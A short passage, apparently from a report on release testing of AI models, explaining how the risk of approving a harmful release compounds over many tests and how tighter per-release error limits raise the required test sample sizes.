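Small losses can add up over several releases, as in approximate simulation, so Zhang and colleagues suggest using a fixed reference version or limiting the total loss. The risk of approving a harmful release also accumulates. If ten harmful candidates each have a 5 per cent chance of approval and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40 per cent. The developer can keep this below 5 per cent by allowing each release an error probability of 0.5 per cent, but the minimum for each slice then rises from about 15,000 examples to about 26,500. Each release also needs a new test set if developers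 have used results from the previous set to improve the model.
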